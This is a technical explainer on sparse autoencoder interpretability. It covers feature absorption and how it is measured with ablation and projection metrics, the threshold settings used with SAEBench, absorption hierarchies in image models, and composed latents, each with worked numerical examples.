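To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually look at a dashboard, a page that shows the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. The website Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for the latents of many public SAEs, including latents 6510 and 1085. A reader of the page for latent 6510 would see words that begin with S and label the latent accordingly. "Short" is missing from the examples, but so are thousands of other S-words, because a dashboard has room for only a few. The page for latent 1085 shows variants of "short" but doesn't show that the latent also supplies the first letter.

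A longer list would not solve the problem. Suppose one latent fires on every S-word and another on only half of them, and neither fires on anything else. Both dashboards will contain only S-words, however many examples they show. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. These correspond to precision and recall, and lists of active examples provide evidence only about precision.

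To estimate recall, a researcher has to start from cases of the concept and check whether the latent fires on them. Reading random text is an inefficient way to find such cases. If a concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and its latent misses 5 percent of those tokens, a reader will find one miss per 20,000 tokens.

Including silent examples does not guarantee an accurate description either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 30 tokens on which a latent fired and 30 on which it did not, and asked for a rule that separated them. The model proposed a rule for 79 percent of randomly chosen latents, but only 26 percent of the latents had a rule that held up reasonably well on new tokens. These figures do not measure absorption, because a rule can fail by being too narrow as well as too broad, but they suggest that a plausible label based on a few dozen examples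 is often a poor guide to when a latent will fire.

Latents for topics also have gaps that their active examples do not reveal. Anthropic's team examined latents that an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet had described as representing brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They had another Claude model rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each topic, and kept the most relevant. The latents were inactive on most of these snippets, even though the team counted a latent as active if it fired anywhere in a snippet's 128 tokens. The brain science latent did not activate on a passage about how scar tissue inhibits axon growth, and the tourism latent did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

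Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and they do not establish absorption. The team found other latents that were active in some of the gaps, including one that fired near the word "brain", but did not test whether they carried the missing concept. The original labels may also have been too broad. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) allows for both explanations in a similar case, a "flower" latent that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In first-letter spelling, the label is not in doubt, and the ablation tests whether another latent carries the concept.

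Larger studies have since found the same weakness. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used language models to write new texts resembling a latent's active examples, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Many latents that seemed interpretable often failed to fire, even though human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider in all seven SAE variants tested.

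Some of these failures probably have a different cause from the gap at "short". *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that latents in TopK SAEs may stop firing when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. This happens mostly to rare latents and to those that are barely among the $k$ highest scores, which a slight change in wording can push below the cutoff. The letter latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied were usually far below the cutoff on the words where they failed to fire, except at the smallest $k$. A sensitivity test detects both problems but cannot distinguish between them.

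### Counting absorbed tokens

A single example shows that absorption can happen in a real model, but not how often. Chanin and colleagues therefore defined an absorption rate, which they calculated for each letter and SAE as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probes, using the 0.03 rule for splits.
2. Collect the letter's tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
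3. Estimate the ablation effect of every active latent on each of these tokens.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Running the model again for every latent and token would be slow, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to a latent as its activation rises from a baseline to its actual value.

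Suppose that the probe correctly classifies 950 S-words and that the main latents do not activate on 300 of them. The researchers test 200 of the 300, and 80 meet both conditions in step 4. Scaling this up to all 300 gives an estimate of 120 absorbed tokens and an absorption rate of 120/950, or about 13 percent. The rate excludes the other 180 misses, even though the main latents do not activate on those either, so it measures only the part of the lost recall that the researchers can trace to one other latent.

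Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and considered each to be near the middle of a range that would work about as well:

| Threshold | Value | Workable range | What they typically saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gain needed to add a main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | About 0.08 for upper-case and lower-case L, under 0.01 where there was no split |
| Similarity to the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 for absorbing latents |
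| Lead in ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | Over 6 for latent 1085, under 0.5 for all others |

The similarity threshold is very lenient. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about ±0.02, so roughly one in nine unrelated latents would pass. The threshold was mainly meant to avoid ablating latents that clearly had nothing to do with the letter. The evidence for absorption comes mostly from the ablation effect.

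They also tried comparing the correct letter's logit with the highest of the wrong ones instead of the average. On the first four layers, this gave a nearly identical curve with slightly higher rates.

### Wider and sparser dictionaries

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. This fits the explanation from the toy model. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

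To test whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with the standard L1 penalty on both models, and also TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in every setting. They trained too few SAEs to rank the designs, but the result makes it unlikely that absorption depends on one company's model or on JumpReLU.

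Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the first-letter test in 2026 with 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They identified absorption by how much of the probe's direction a latent supplied, without ablations, so their rates are not directly comparable to the original ones, but they found the same trends. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average absorption rate was 22 to 32 percent when 20 to 40 latents were active per token. In every TopK SAE with at least 160 active latents per token, the average was 2.4 percent or less.

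More active latents thus nearly eliminated absorption, but the letter latents became much less precise. These are the averages for the best-aligned latent of each letter in the widest TopK SAEs:

| Active latents per token | Precision | F1 | Letter's tokens where only a more specific latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |

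The middle setting has the best F1 of the three, but more than half of the latent's firings are still wrong. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first letter with about 96 percent accuracy. This supports Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that adjusting an SAE's width or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem.

A low absorption rate does not guarantee good recall either. In the 2026 test, the absorption rate of SAEs with an ordinary ReLU activation never exceeded 7.8 percent. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens. No other latent covered the remaining tokens, so these SAEs had no latent that properly represented the letter.

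The share of false negatives due to absorption depends on the SAE. In TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and at most 80 active, absorbing latents accounted for 50 to 71 percent of the tokens that the main latents missed. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at all 36 SAEs together, this time using the narrowest latent that covered most of a letter's tokens, absorption explained only 19 percent of the misses.

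The main latents also miss some words because the model encodes their first letter weakly. Many of the missed B-words were Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-". The probe correctly classified 84 such verbs that the main latents missed, but only one was a case of absorption. For verbs with the Indonesian prefix "meN-", absorption accounted for 6 of 243 such misses. The encoding is strong enough for a probe to detect but apparently too weak to activate the SAE's letter latent. A correct probe classification is therefore not sufficient evidence that another latent has absorbed the concept.

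### Absorption that the original rate misses

Chanin and colleagues regard their rate as a conservative estimate, since its purpose was to establish that absorption occurs in real models. It counts a token only when a single absorbing latent dominates. If two latents each have an ablation effect of 3 on a token, neither leads by 1.0 and the token does not count, even though the main latent does not activate and other latents clearly represent the letter.

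The rate also doesn't include partial absorption, which the team saw in both Gemma Scope's SAEs and the toy model. The rate is the same whether a latent fires at 5 percent of its usual strength or at full strength.

The rate also cannot be used in every layer. In the spelling prompts, the model first represents the letter at the word's position, and attention then copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This copying happens around layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. After that, switching off a latent at the word's position has little effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter, so the rate would be close to zero. Chanin and colleagues therefore did not use it after layer 17, which excludes the last eight of the model's 26 layers. They expect absorption to continue in those layers, but ablating latents at the word's position cannot detect it.

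Requiring ablations also limits which concepts can be tested, because researchers need a prompt that reliably makes the model state the concept in a single token. Such a prompt is easy to find for first letters but difficult for something like sarcasm. Later versions of the test avoid ablations by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, and researchers have begun to use them beyond spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, applies such a test to GPT-2 for both first letters and families of related concepts.

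## Measuring partial and shared absorption

The ablation-based rate counts a token as absorbed only if every main latent is silent and one other latent clearly dominates. Karvonen and colleagues found that in most cases of absorption in some SAEs, the main latent still fires weakly, several absorbing latents together make up the difference, or both. For the absorption test in SAEBench, they therefore dropped ablation and measured how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. Chanin and colleagues describe the same changes in an appendix, and Chanin helped to write the SAEBench version.

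The new test doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it also works in late layers. It needs less compute, too. On one consumer graphics card, it takes about 26 minutes per SAE, after 33 minutes of setup that researchers can reuse for other SAEs.

### Scoring one token

A latent's contribution is its activation multiplied by the similarity between its decoder direction and the probe's direction. For each token, let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total contribution of the absorbing latents. Let $R$ be the projection of the model's own activation onto the probe's direction, which stands for how much of the concept there was to represent. A token can score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

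1. The probe classifies the token correctly.
2. $M < R$, so the main latents supply less of the direction than the model's activation contains.
3. $A/R$ reaches a chosen threshold, so other latents supply a large enough share of the direction.

A latent can count as absorbing only if its contribution is positive and its similarity to the probe reaches a second threshold. Another setting caps the number of absorbing latents and keeps those with the largest contributions. The score is then

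$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that fail another condition score 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens the probe classifies correctly. A high score means a lot of absorption, but Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score so that higher is better in all their charts.

Suppose the model's activation on "short" has a projection of 10 onto the "starts with S" direction. The main latent contributes 2 and the absorbing latents contribute 6. Because the main latent contributes less than 10 and the absorbing latents supply 60 percent of the projection, the token passes unless the threshold is higher. Its score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

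The score leaves out the other 2 units of the original 10. It measures how the SAE divides the part of the concept that its latents carry, not how much of the concept they carry. If the contributions were 0.2 and 0.6, the score would still be 0.75, although the latents would supply only 8 percent of the direction. Only the threshold on $A/R$ can exclude such a token.

### Weak firing and recall

As in the toy model, whether the main latent "catches" a partly absorbed token depends on the cut-off for firing. The absorption score does not depend on that cut-off, so "short" scores 0.75 either way. Four invented S-words, each with a projection of 10, show how far the quantities can diverge:

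| Word | Main latent's contribution | Absorbing latents' contribution | Cut-off at zero | Cut-off at half the usual strength | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 8 | 0 | hit | hit | 0 |
| "short" | 2 | 6 | hit | miss | 0.75 |
| "snake" | 0 | 8 | miss | miss | 1 |
| "sulk" | 0 | 0 | miss | miss | 0 |

Recall is 50 percent with the lower cut-off and 25 percent with the higher one, and the average absorption score is 0.44. The SAE does not capture the first letter of "sulk", so that word lowers recall without adding to absorption. Chanin and colleagues think a measure that includes weak firing is better for estimating how much absorption an SAE contains. They prefer to count only tokens on which the main latent does not fire when testing whether absorption makes a latent a worse classifier.

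*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the score as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover, so three such cases out of ten give 30 percent. The published formula gives 30 percent only if other latents contribute nothing on the remaining seven. If the main latent contributes 6 and other latents contribute 2 on each of those seven, the formula gives (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.25)/10, or 47.5 percent.

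SAEBench also reports a stricter figure. As *AdaptiveK* (2025) explains, this full absorption rate is the share of tokens on which the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies most of the letter's direction. The two figures can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main components of Gemma-2-2B and tested two SAEs on the pruned model's residual stream at layer 12:

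| SAE | Average absorption score | Full absorption rate | Main latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 0.106 | 0.102 | 1.2 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 0.355 | 0.001 | 2.4 |

The SAE trained on the pruned model has over three times as much absorption by the average score, but almost no full absorption. One likely reason is that it has more main latents per letter, and all of them must be inactive for a token to count as fully absorbed. Gupte and colleagues also treat higher absorption scores as better in the caption of their chart of these results. That would be right for SAEBench's charts, where the scores are reversed, but the scores here are not.

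### The same name with different settings

The published settings are as permissive as possible. Karvonen and colleagues list thresholds of 0 for $A/R$ and −1 for similarity, which every latent meets, and they allow as many absorbing latents as the dictionary contains. Any shortfall in the main latents therefore counts as absorption if any other latent makes even a small positive contribution.

Some of these contributions will be accidental. In Gemma-2-2B, unrelated latents that point slightly towards the probe's direction have an average similarity to it of about 0.017. Suppose that 80 unrelated latents are active, half of them point slightly that way, and each fires as strongly as a main latent with a similarity of 0.6. Those 40 latents contribute 40 × 0.017, or 0.68, compared with the main latent's 0.6. If the model's own projection is larger than 0.6, the score is about 0.53, although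 no latent has absorbed anything. The other 40 latents point slightly away and would roughly cancel this out, but the formula ignores negative contributions.

This example is extreme, since most unrelated latents probably fire less strongly than that. Accidental contributions should also add up as more latents become active, so they cannot explain why Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at a higher L0. They could still inflate the scores of individual SAEs.

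Other researchers exclude weak contributions. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a similarity of at least 0.025 and a share of at least 40 percent. It describes these as the original SAEBench settings, but they differ from the published table. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the minimum similarity to 0.1 and allows at most three absorbing latents.

The choice can change the result for the worked example completely. Suppose that the absorbing latents' 6 units consist of 3.5 from a "short" latent with a similarity of 0.12, 1.5 from two latents with similarities of about 0.05, and 1 from many accidental contributions with similarities below 0.025. The main latent still contributes 2:

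| Settings | Minimum similarity | Minimum $A/R$ | Contribution that counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 |
| *AbsTopK* | 0.025 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.71 |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0 |

With the strictest settings, the "short" latent supplies only 35 percent of the direction, so the token fails the third condition and scores zero. Absorption scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same settings, which may differ even when the papers name the same benchmark.

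### When the probe is wrong

All of these settings treat the probe's direction as the concept's true direction in the model. But a probe will use anything in the activations that helps it separate the two groups. Almost every English word that starts with Q has U as its second letter, so a "starts with Q" probe may pick up part of the direction for "second letter is U".

Suppose the model has orthogonal directions $q$ and $u$ for these two concepts, and the probe learns $p = 0.8q + 0.6u$. The SAE is perfect, with one clean latent for each concept, and both latents fire with strength 5 on "queen". The Q latent contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the U latent contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. The model's activation has a projection of 7 onto the probe, so the Q latent appears to fall short and the U latent appears to absorb the rest. The score is 3/7, or 0.43. This token would pass even the strictest settings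 above, so raising the thresholds does not prevent a correlated probe from producing false absorption.

An error in a direction that none of the active latents share does less harm because it reduces the contributions of the main and absorbing latents by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

Another weakness of comparing $M$ with $R$ is that the formula for $R$ does not subtract background projection. Activations may have some projection onto the "starts with S" direction even on words that start with other letters. The probe can correct for this background level with a constant, and the SAE can reproduce it with the constant in its decoder. If 4 of the 10 units in the worked example were background, a main latent that contributed 6 would account for everything specific to S but would still appear to fall short.

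In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, an audit by the independent researcher kubadvorak, the projection and ablation methods disagree on whether SAEs absorb the property of being capitalised. The projection method gave a rate of 0.12 for absorption by a single dominant latent, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. The ablation method found no absorption in any of 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

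kubadvorak suggests that the projection method overstates absorption when many latents share a property and the model's output does not depend on it. The effect is small and comes from one property. It also matters what we want to know. If the question is whether the dictionary contains a concept, a latent that carries the concept's direction is relevant even if the model ignores it on a particular task. If the question is whether the model uses that latent, the ablation result is more informative.

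The score leaves out tokens the probe misclassifies. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to expect the main latents to detect a concept the probe cannot detect. This keeps gaps in the model from counting against the SAE, but it also limits the test to cases that are relatively easy to detect. If a probe recognises only 60 of 100 S-words, the score covers only those 60. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by using only letters whose probes have an F1 above 0.6.

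Weak probes are probably a bigger problem in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that several tests based on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns for Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to the smaller model being less capable with concepts such as spelling and professions, and base their main comparisons on Gemma.

### Hard and soft absorption in images

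Even a perfect set of letter probes would cover only spelling. A post on the forum LessWrong, *looking for feature absorption automatically*, gives an example of a more worrying gap, in which a latent for deceptive behaviour does not activate on deception that happens on Mondays.

Absorption is harder to measure in families of related words. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a test that measured how often the members of a family share the same strongest latent. The test failed, which they attributed largely to family size. Even if every word has a different strongest latent, the measure gives 25 percent for a family of four and 10 percent for a family of ten. Their estimated threshold for absorption was also higher for small families, so the threshold and the measured sharing tended to rise together regardless of what the SAE had learned. First letters avoid this problem because the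 absorption score compares contributions within a single token.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in images without labels or probes. They trained six types of SAE, with about 6,144 latents each, on activations from three image models: CLIP, which learns from images and their captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that handles both text and images. The images came from CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web.

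They first set out what a good hierarchy of latents should look like, and chose a measure for each requirement:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent represents an understandable concept | How similar the images that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of the same parent are related | How similar their strongest images are |
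| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | Share of their joint firings on which it does |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| Parent and child become stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, on images where any child fires |

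Grandien and colleagues use "hard absorption" for cases where the parent's latent is inactive even though a child's latent is active. In "soft absorption", the parent's latent weakens as the child's strengthens.

Soft absorption is the pattern that partial absorption produces across many inputs. Suppose that a child's latent always adds half as much of the parent's direction as of the child's, and that the parent has a strength of 1 in every image. In an image where the child has a strength of 0.4, its latent supplies 0.2 of the parent, which leaves 0.8 for the parent's own latent. When the child's strength is 1.6, the parent's latent supplies only 0.2, and when it is 2, the parent's latent does not fire. With a perfect probe for the parent, the SAEBench scores for these three images would be 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

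Grandien and colleagues looked for parent and child latents by comparing activations on 500,000 images for CLIP and DINOv2, and on a smaller set for Gemma. They linked two latents if one was active on at least 90 percent of the other's firings, giving more weight to strong firings. They then removed latents with implausibly many children and small groups that were mostly noise, and took their measurements on a separate set of images.

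For a standard TopK SAE trained on CLIP, this produced a hierarchy of about 2,120 latents, roughly a third of the dictionary, with 225 parents averaging 13 children each. The children were generally more specific than their parents, and children of the same parent were related. But the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent, and parents often fired without any of their children. The hierarchies were smaller for DINOv2 (about 833 latents and 124 parents) and Gemma-4 (854 latents and 25 parents), but the main trends were similar, so Grandien and colleagues blamed SAE training rather than the image models.

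The average correlation between a parent and its strongest child was above zero for every type of SAE. However, every type, including those designed to learn hierarchies, also had many parents with a negative correlation, as expected under soft absorption.

We cannot tell from the study how common hard absorption is, because the 90 percent rule excludes the worst cases. If a "dog" latent does not activate on most pictures of golden retrievers, the method will not identify it as the parent of the "golden retriever" latent. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked latents by the similarity of their activations, parent latents were active in a smaller share of the cases where their children fired.

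The evidence for soft absorption is also indirect. A close-up of a tennis racket may show the racket clearly but little of the game, so a "tennis" latent could reasonably fire less strongly. Grandien and colleagues make a similar point about eggs, which a model may recognise without being sure that they came from a chicken. They did not test whether the child's decoder direction supplies the missing part of the parent, which is what the SAEBench score measures. They checked their measures of specificity and similarity against ImageNet, a collection of labelled images with a known hierarchy, and found the child more specific than its parent in 94 percent of pairs. But a class label is either present or absent, so this check cannot validate a measure of activation strength.

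First letters are probably not typical of the concepts on a coverage list. Every word has exactly one first letter, and the latents that absorb it mostly represent meanings unrelated to spelling. In images, a parent concept and its child usually share some content, although one CLIP hierarchy put swimming pools and billiard tables under the same "pool" latent. Results also vary by letter. Gupte and colleagues reported an average absorption score of 0.106 for the SAE trained on the original Gemma model, with a standard deviation of 0.103 across letters.

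The image results make it less likely that general latents weaken only in spelling tasks. But the 0.12 for capitalisation, which disappeared under ablation, suggests that the amount of absorption depends heavily on the concept and the method. A score for first letters is therefore poor evidence of how much absorption affects "sarcasm" or "deception" in the same dictionary. Measuring that would require reliable labels and a good probe for each concept.

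## Latents that fire for combinations of concepts

Sparsity can also lead an SAE to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", although neither concept implies the other.

### What a combination saves and costs

For the three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six separate latents, with two active per input, or nine combined latents, with one active per input. Suppose the model has a direction of length 1 for each colour and each shape, that these directions are all orthogonal, and that the model always represents an input's colour and shape at strength 1.

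If $b$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square, the activation for a blue square is $b + s$. Separate latents for blue and square each fire at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A "blue square" latent with a decoder direction of length 1 points along the diagonal, $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, and reproduces the same vector by firing at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent's L1 penalty is 29 percent lower. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty for the same geometric reason, and in a TopK SAE the combined latent also frees one of the $k$ places.

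An encoder can detect the combination of blue and square even though it can only add up weighted inputs. If the "blue square" latent has a weight of 0.71 on blue and on square, and −0.71 on every other colour and shape, a blue square produces 1.41, a blue circle 0 and a red circle −1.41, so the latent fires only on the blue square.

The price is a larger dictionary, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of properties:

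| Properties | Separate latents | Combined latents | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 sizes | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |

An SAE's width is fixed before training, so the 80 extra latents in the middle row are no longer available for other concepts. Each is also useful on only one input in 100, instead of one in ten.

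Combined latents also lose accuracy when the relative strengths of their concepts vary, because a decoder direction adds its parts in a fixed ratio. If blue has a strength of 1 and square a strength of 0.5, a "blue square" latent that weights both equally fits best when it reconstructs each at 0.75. This leaves a squared error of 0.125 but lowers the L1 norm from 1.5 to 1.06, so the combined latent gives a lower total loss only if the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is above about 0.28.

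Composition therefore lowers the loss most when the combinations are few and common, their parts have similar strengths, and the dictionary has latents to spare. An SAE can also learn latents for only some combinations. At strength 1, a latent for a combination that occurs on a share $p$ of inputs lowers the average loss by about $0.59\lambda p$. If blue squares are far more common than the other combinations, an SAE with seven latents might keep the six separate ones and add "blue square". The "blue" latent would then fire on blue circles and blue triangles but not on blue squares.

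### Pairs in a two-dimensional toy model

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. The data had four features in two sets, $x_1$ or $x_2$ and $y_1$ or $y_2$, like two colours and two shapes. A small model compressed them into two dimensions, storing $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as opposite directions along the other. The SAEs then trained on these activations.

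| Training inputs | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|
| Always one $x$ and one $y$, equally strong | Mostly pairs; only one of five SAEs found even one of the original features |
| Always one $x$ and one $y$, with independent strengths | Clean pairs at almost every learning rate and sparsity penalty |
| A single feature on 75% of inputs, a pair on 25% | Sometimes the original features, but not reliably |

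Readers raised two objections in the comments. One reader pointed out that the SAE receives only the two-dimensional activations, which do not show which axes the experimenters intended. Many other pairs of axes would describe the same plane equally well, so learning a rotated pair is not obviously a failure.

Another commenter argued that the data favoured the pairs, which were arguably the true features, because every input lies exactly on a diagonal between the axes when both features are equally strong. The commenter added that when the strengths are independent, the data fill a square evenly and their main axes are also the diagonals.

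This last claim is not quite right, since an evenly filled square has the same variance in every direction. But the L1 penalty does favour the diagonals. For an input with strengths $x$ and $y$, latents along the original axes cost $x + y$. Latents along the diagonals cost

$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{|x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(x, y)$$

With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.94. The diagonals' average is 6 percent lower and they reconstruct the data equally well, so the commenter's conclusion holds.

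The calculation also shows that these latents can fire when one of the concepts in their combination is absent. When $x_1$ has a strength of 1 and $y_1$ a strength of 0.5, an exact reconstruction needs the "$x_1$ and $y_1$" latent and, more weakly, the "$x_1$ and $y_2$" latent, although $y_2$ is absent.

Anders accepted the criticism and agreed that on the first dataset the SAE "isn't really learning" composed features, because the features in the data were not the ones the post had claimed. Anders had not noticed that the second dataset also favoured the diagonals. After another month of work, Anders no longer thought two sets of this kind were the best way to study the problem.

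The objections apply less to the third dataset, where most inputs contain a single feature and so reveal the original axes. But the sparsity penalty doesn't explain the latents for pairs of features there. A single feature incurs an average penalty of 0.5 with its own latent and 0.71 with two diagonal ones. Over the whole dataset, the average is 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the diagonals. By this calculation, the original features have the lower penalty once more than about 22 percent of inputs contain only one feature.

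The SAEs that still learned pairs had therefore probably got stuck during training. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiments, noticed a similar problem in the first dataset, where few SAEs learned directions exactly along the diagonals even though doing so would have minimised the loss. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often.

A two-by-two design is also unusually favourable to composition, because it has as many combinations as features, so representing the combinations takes no extra latents. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features when the sets were much larger. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that an L1 penalty favours latents for pairs when features almost always occur together and the dictionary has room for the pairs.

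### Splitting the "Einstein" latent

The original features of a language model are not known, so Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Some latents added information that the narrower SAE lacked. Others could replace existing latents, and these swaps reduced the number of active latents on average. A few of the replacements closely resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as a "blue square" direction would resemble both "blue" and "square".

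To look for the parts directly, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. If many of those directions are sums of a few more basic ones, a small dictionary should be able to rebuild them. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

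The meta-SAE split a latent that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein into parts that Leask and colleagues describe as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent split into sports, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues and activities. The latent for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities, which is harder to explain.

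They tested the decompositions on 1,000 latents by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick that latent from five options. It succeeded 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough. For example, the model could pick the Einstein latent from "German" and "scientist" if the other options were about punctuation and cooking, even if the decomposition were only roughly right.

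The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may be noise or may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-latents were similar to latents in an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing them with those latents reduced performance only slightly once the encoder had been retrained. That supports the idea that wide SAEs combine what narrow ones represent separately. But it doesn't show that the meta-latents are basic, because a meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse and may learn combinations of its own.

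The Einstein latent shows how one latent can both compose and absorb concepts. Its decoder combines "German", "scientist" and "starts with E", none of which implies another. But a mention of Einstein implies all three, so the latent is also a child of each. If the "starts with E" latent does not fire on "Einstein", the Einstein latent has absorbed the first letter, and it may have absorbed "German" and "scientist" in the same way. Leask and colleagues analysed decoder directions and did not check which other latents failed to fire, so their decomposition shows that the latent's decoder contains these directions but not that the latent has absorbed the concepts.

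Strictly speaking, this latent is composed only in its decoder, because it fires on mentions of one man, not on every German scientist whose name starts with E. A "blue square" latent is composed in its encoder too, since it fires on the whole combination. Composition still overlaps with absorption here, because every blue square is blue. In the seven-latent dictionary above, "blue square" has absorbed cases from both "blue" and "square". The nine-latent dictionary has no separate "blue" and "square" latents that could develop gaps, so it shows composition without absorption.

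*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether the latents that fire for a noun still fire when an adjective precedes it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some for "yellow". In artificial data with 70 features, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this ideal. When two features appeared together, the active latents were nearly the union of those active for each feature alone.

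The result was different in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. The study compared the latents active at the noun in prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives switched off latents that had been active for the noun alone. This would happen if the SAE used a different latent for the combination, such as "yellow shovel", but it could also happen without one. The adjective changes the model's activation at the noun, which may be enough to change which latents are active. And in a TopK SAE, any newly active latent must displace another, whether or not it represents a combination.

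### What decoder similarity measures

Papers that compare SAE designs often report a composition score that ignores firing altogether. For each latent, they find the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar, and then average these similarities over all $m$ latents:

$$\text{composition score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Bussmann and colleagues used this measure to evaluate their Matryoshka SAEs, and *Tree SAE* (2026) and Jin and colleagues adopted it. It relies on combined latents sharing parts. "Blue square" and "blue circle" both contain the blue direction, so their similarity is 0.5, whereas "blue" and "square" have a similarity of 0.

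The score works for the dictionaries of six and nine latents, but it is easy to construct others for which it fails:

| Dictionary | Does it contain composed latents? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six latents, one per colour and shape | no | 0 |
| Nine latents, one per combination | yes | 0.50 |
| Only "blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle" | yes | 0 |
| The four diagonals of the two-dimensional toy model | yes | 0 |
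| "Starts with S" and a "short" latent that has fully absorbed it | no | 0.71 |
| Two identical latents for "blue" | no | 1 |

The score measures how much decoder directions overlap. Composition can cause overlap, but so can absorption, duplicate latents, and a model's use of similar directions for related concepts. A low score also does not rule out composition, because combined latents that share no parts can be orthogonal.

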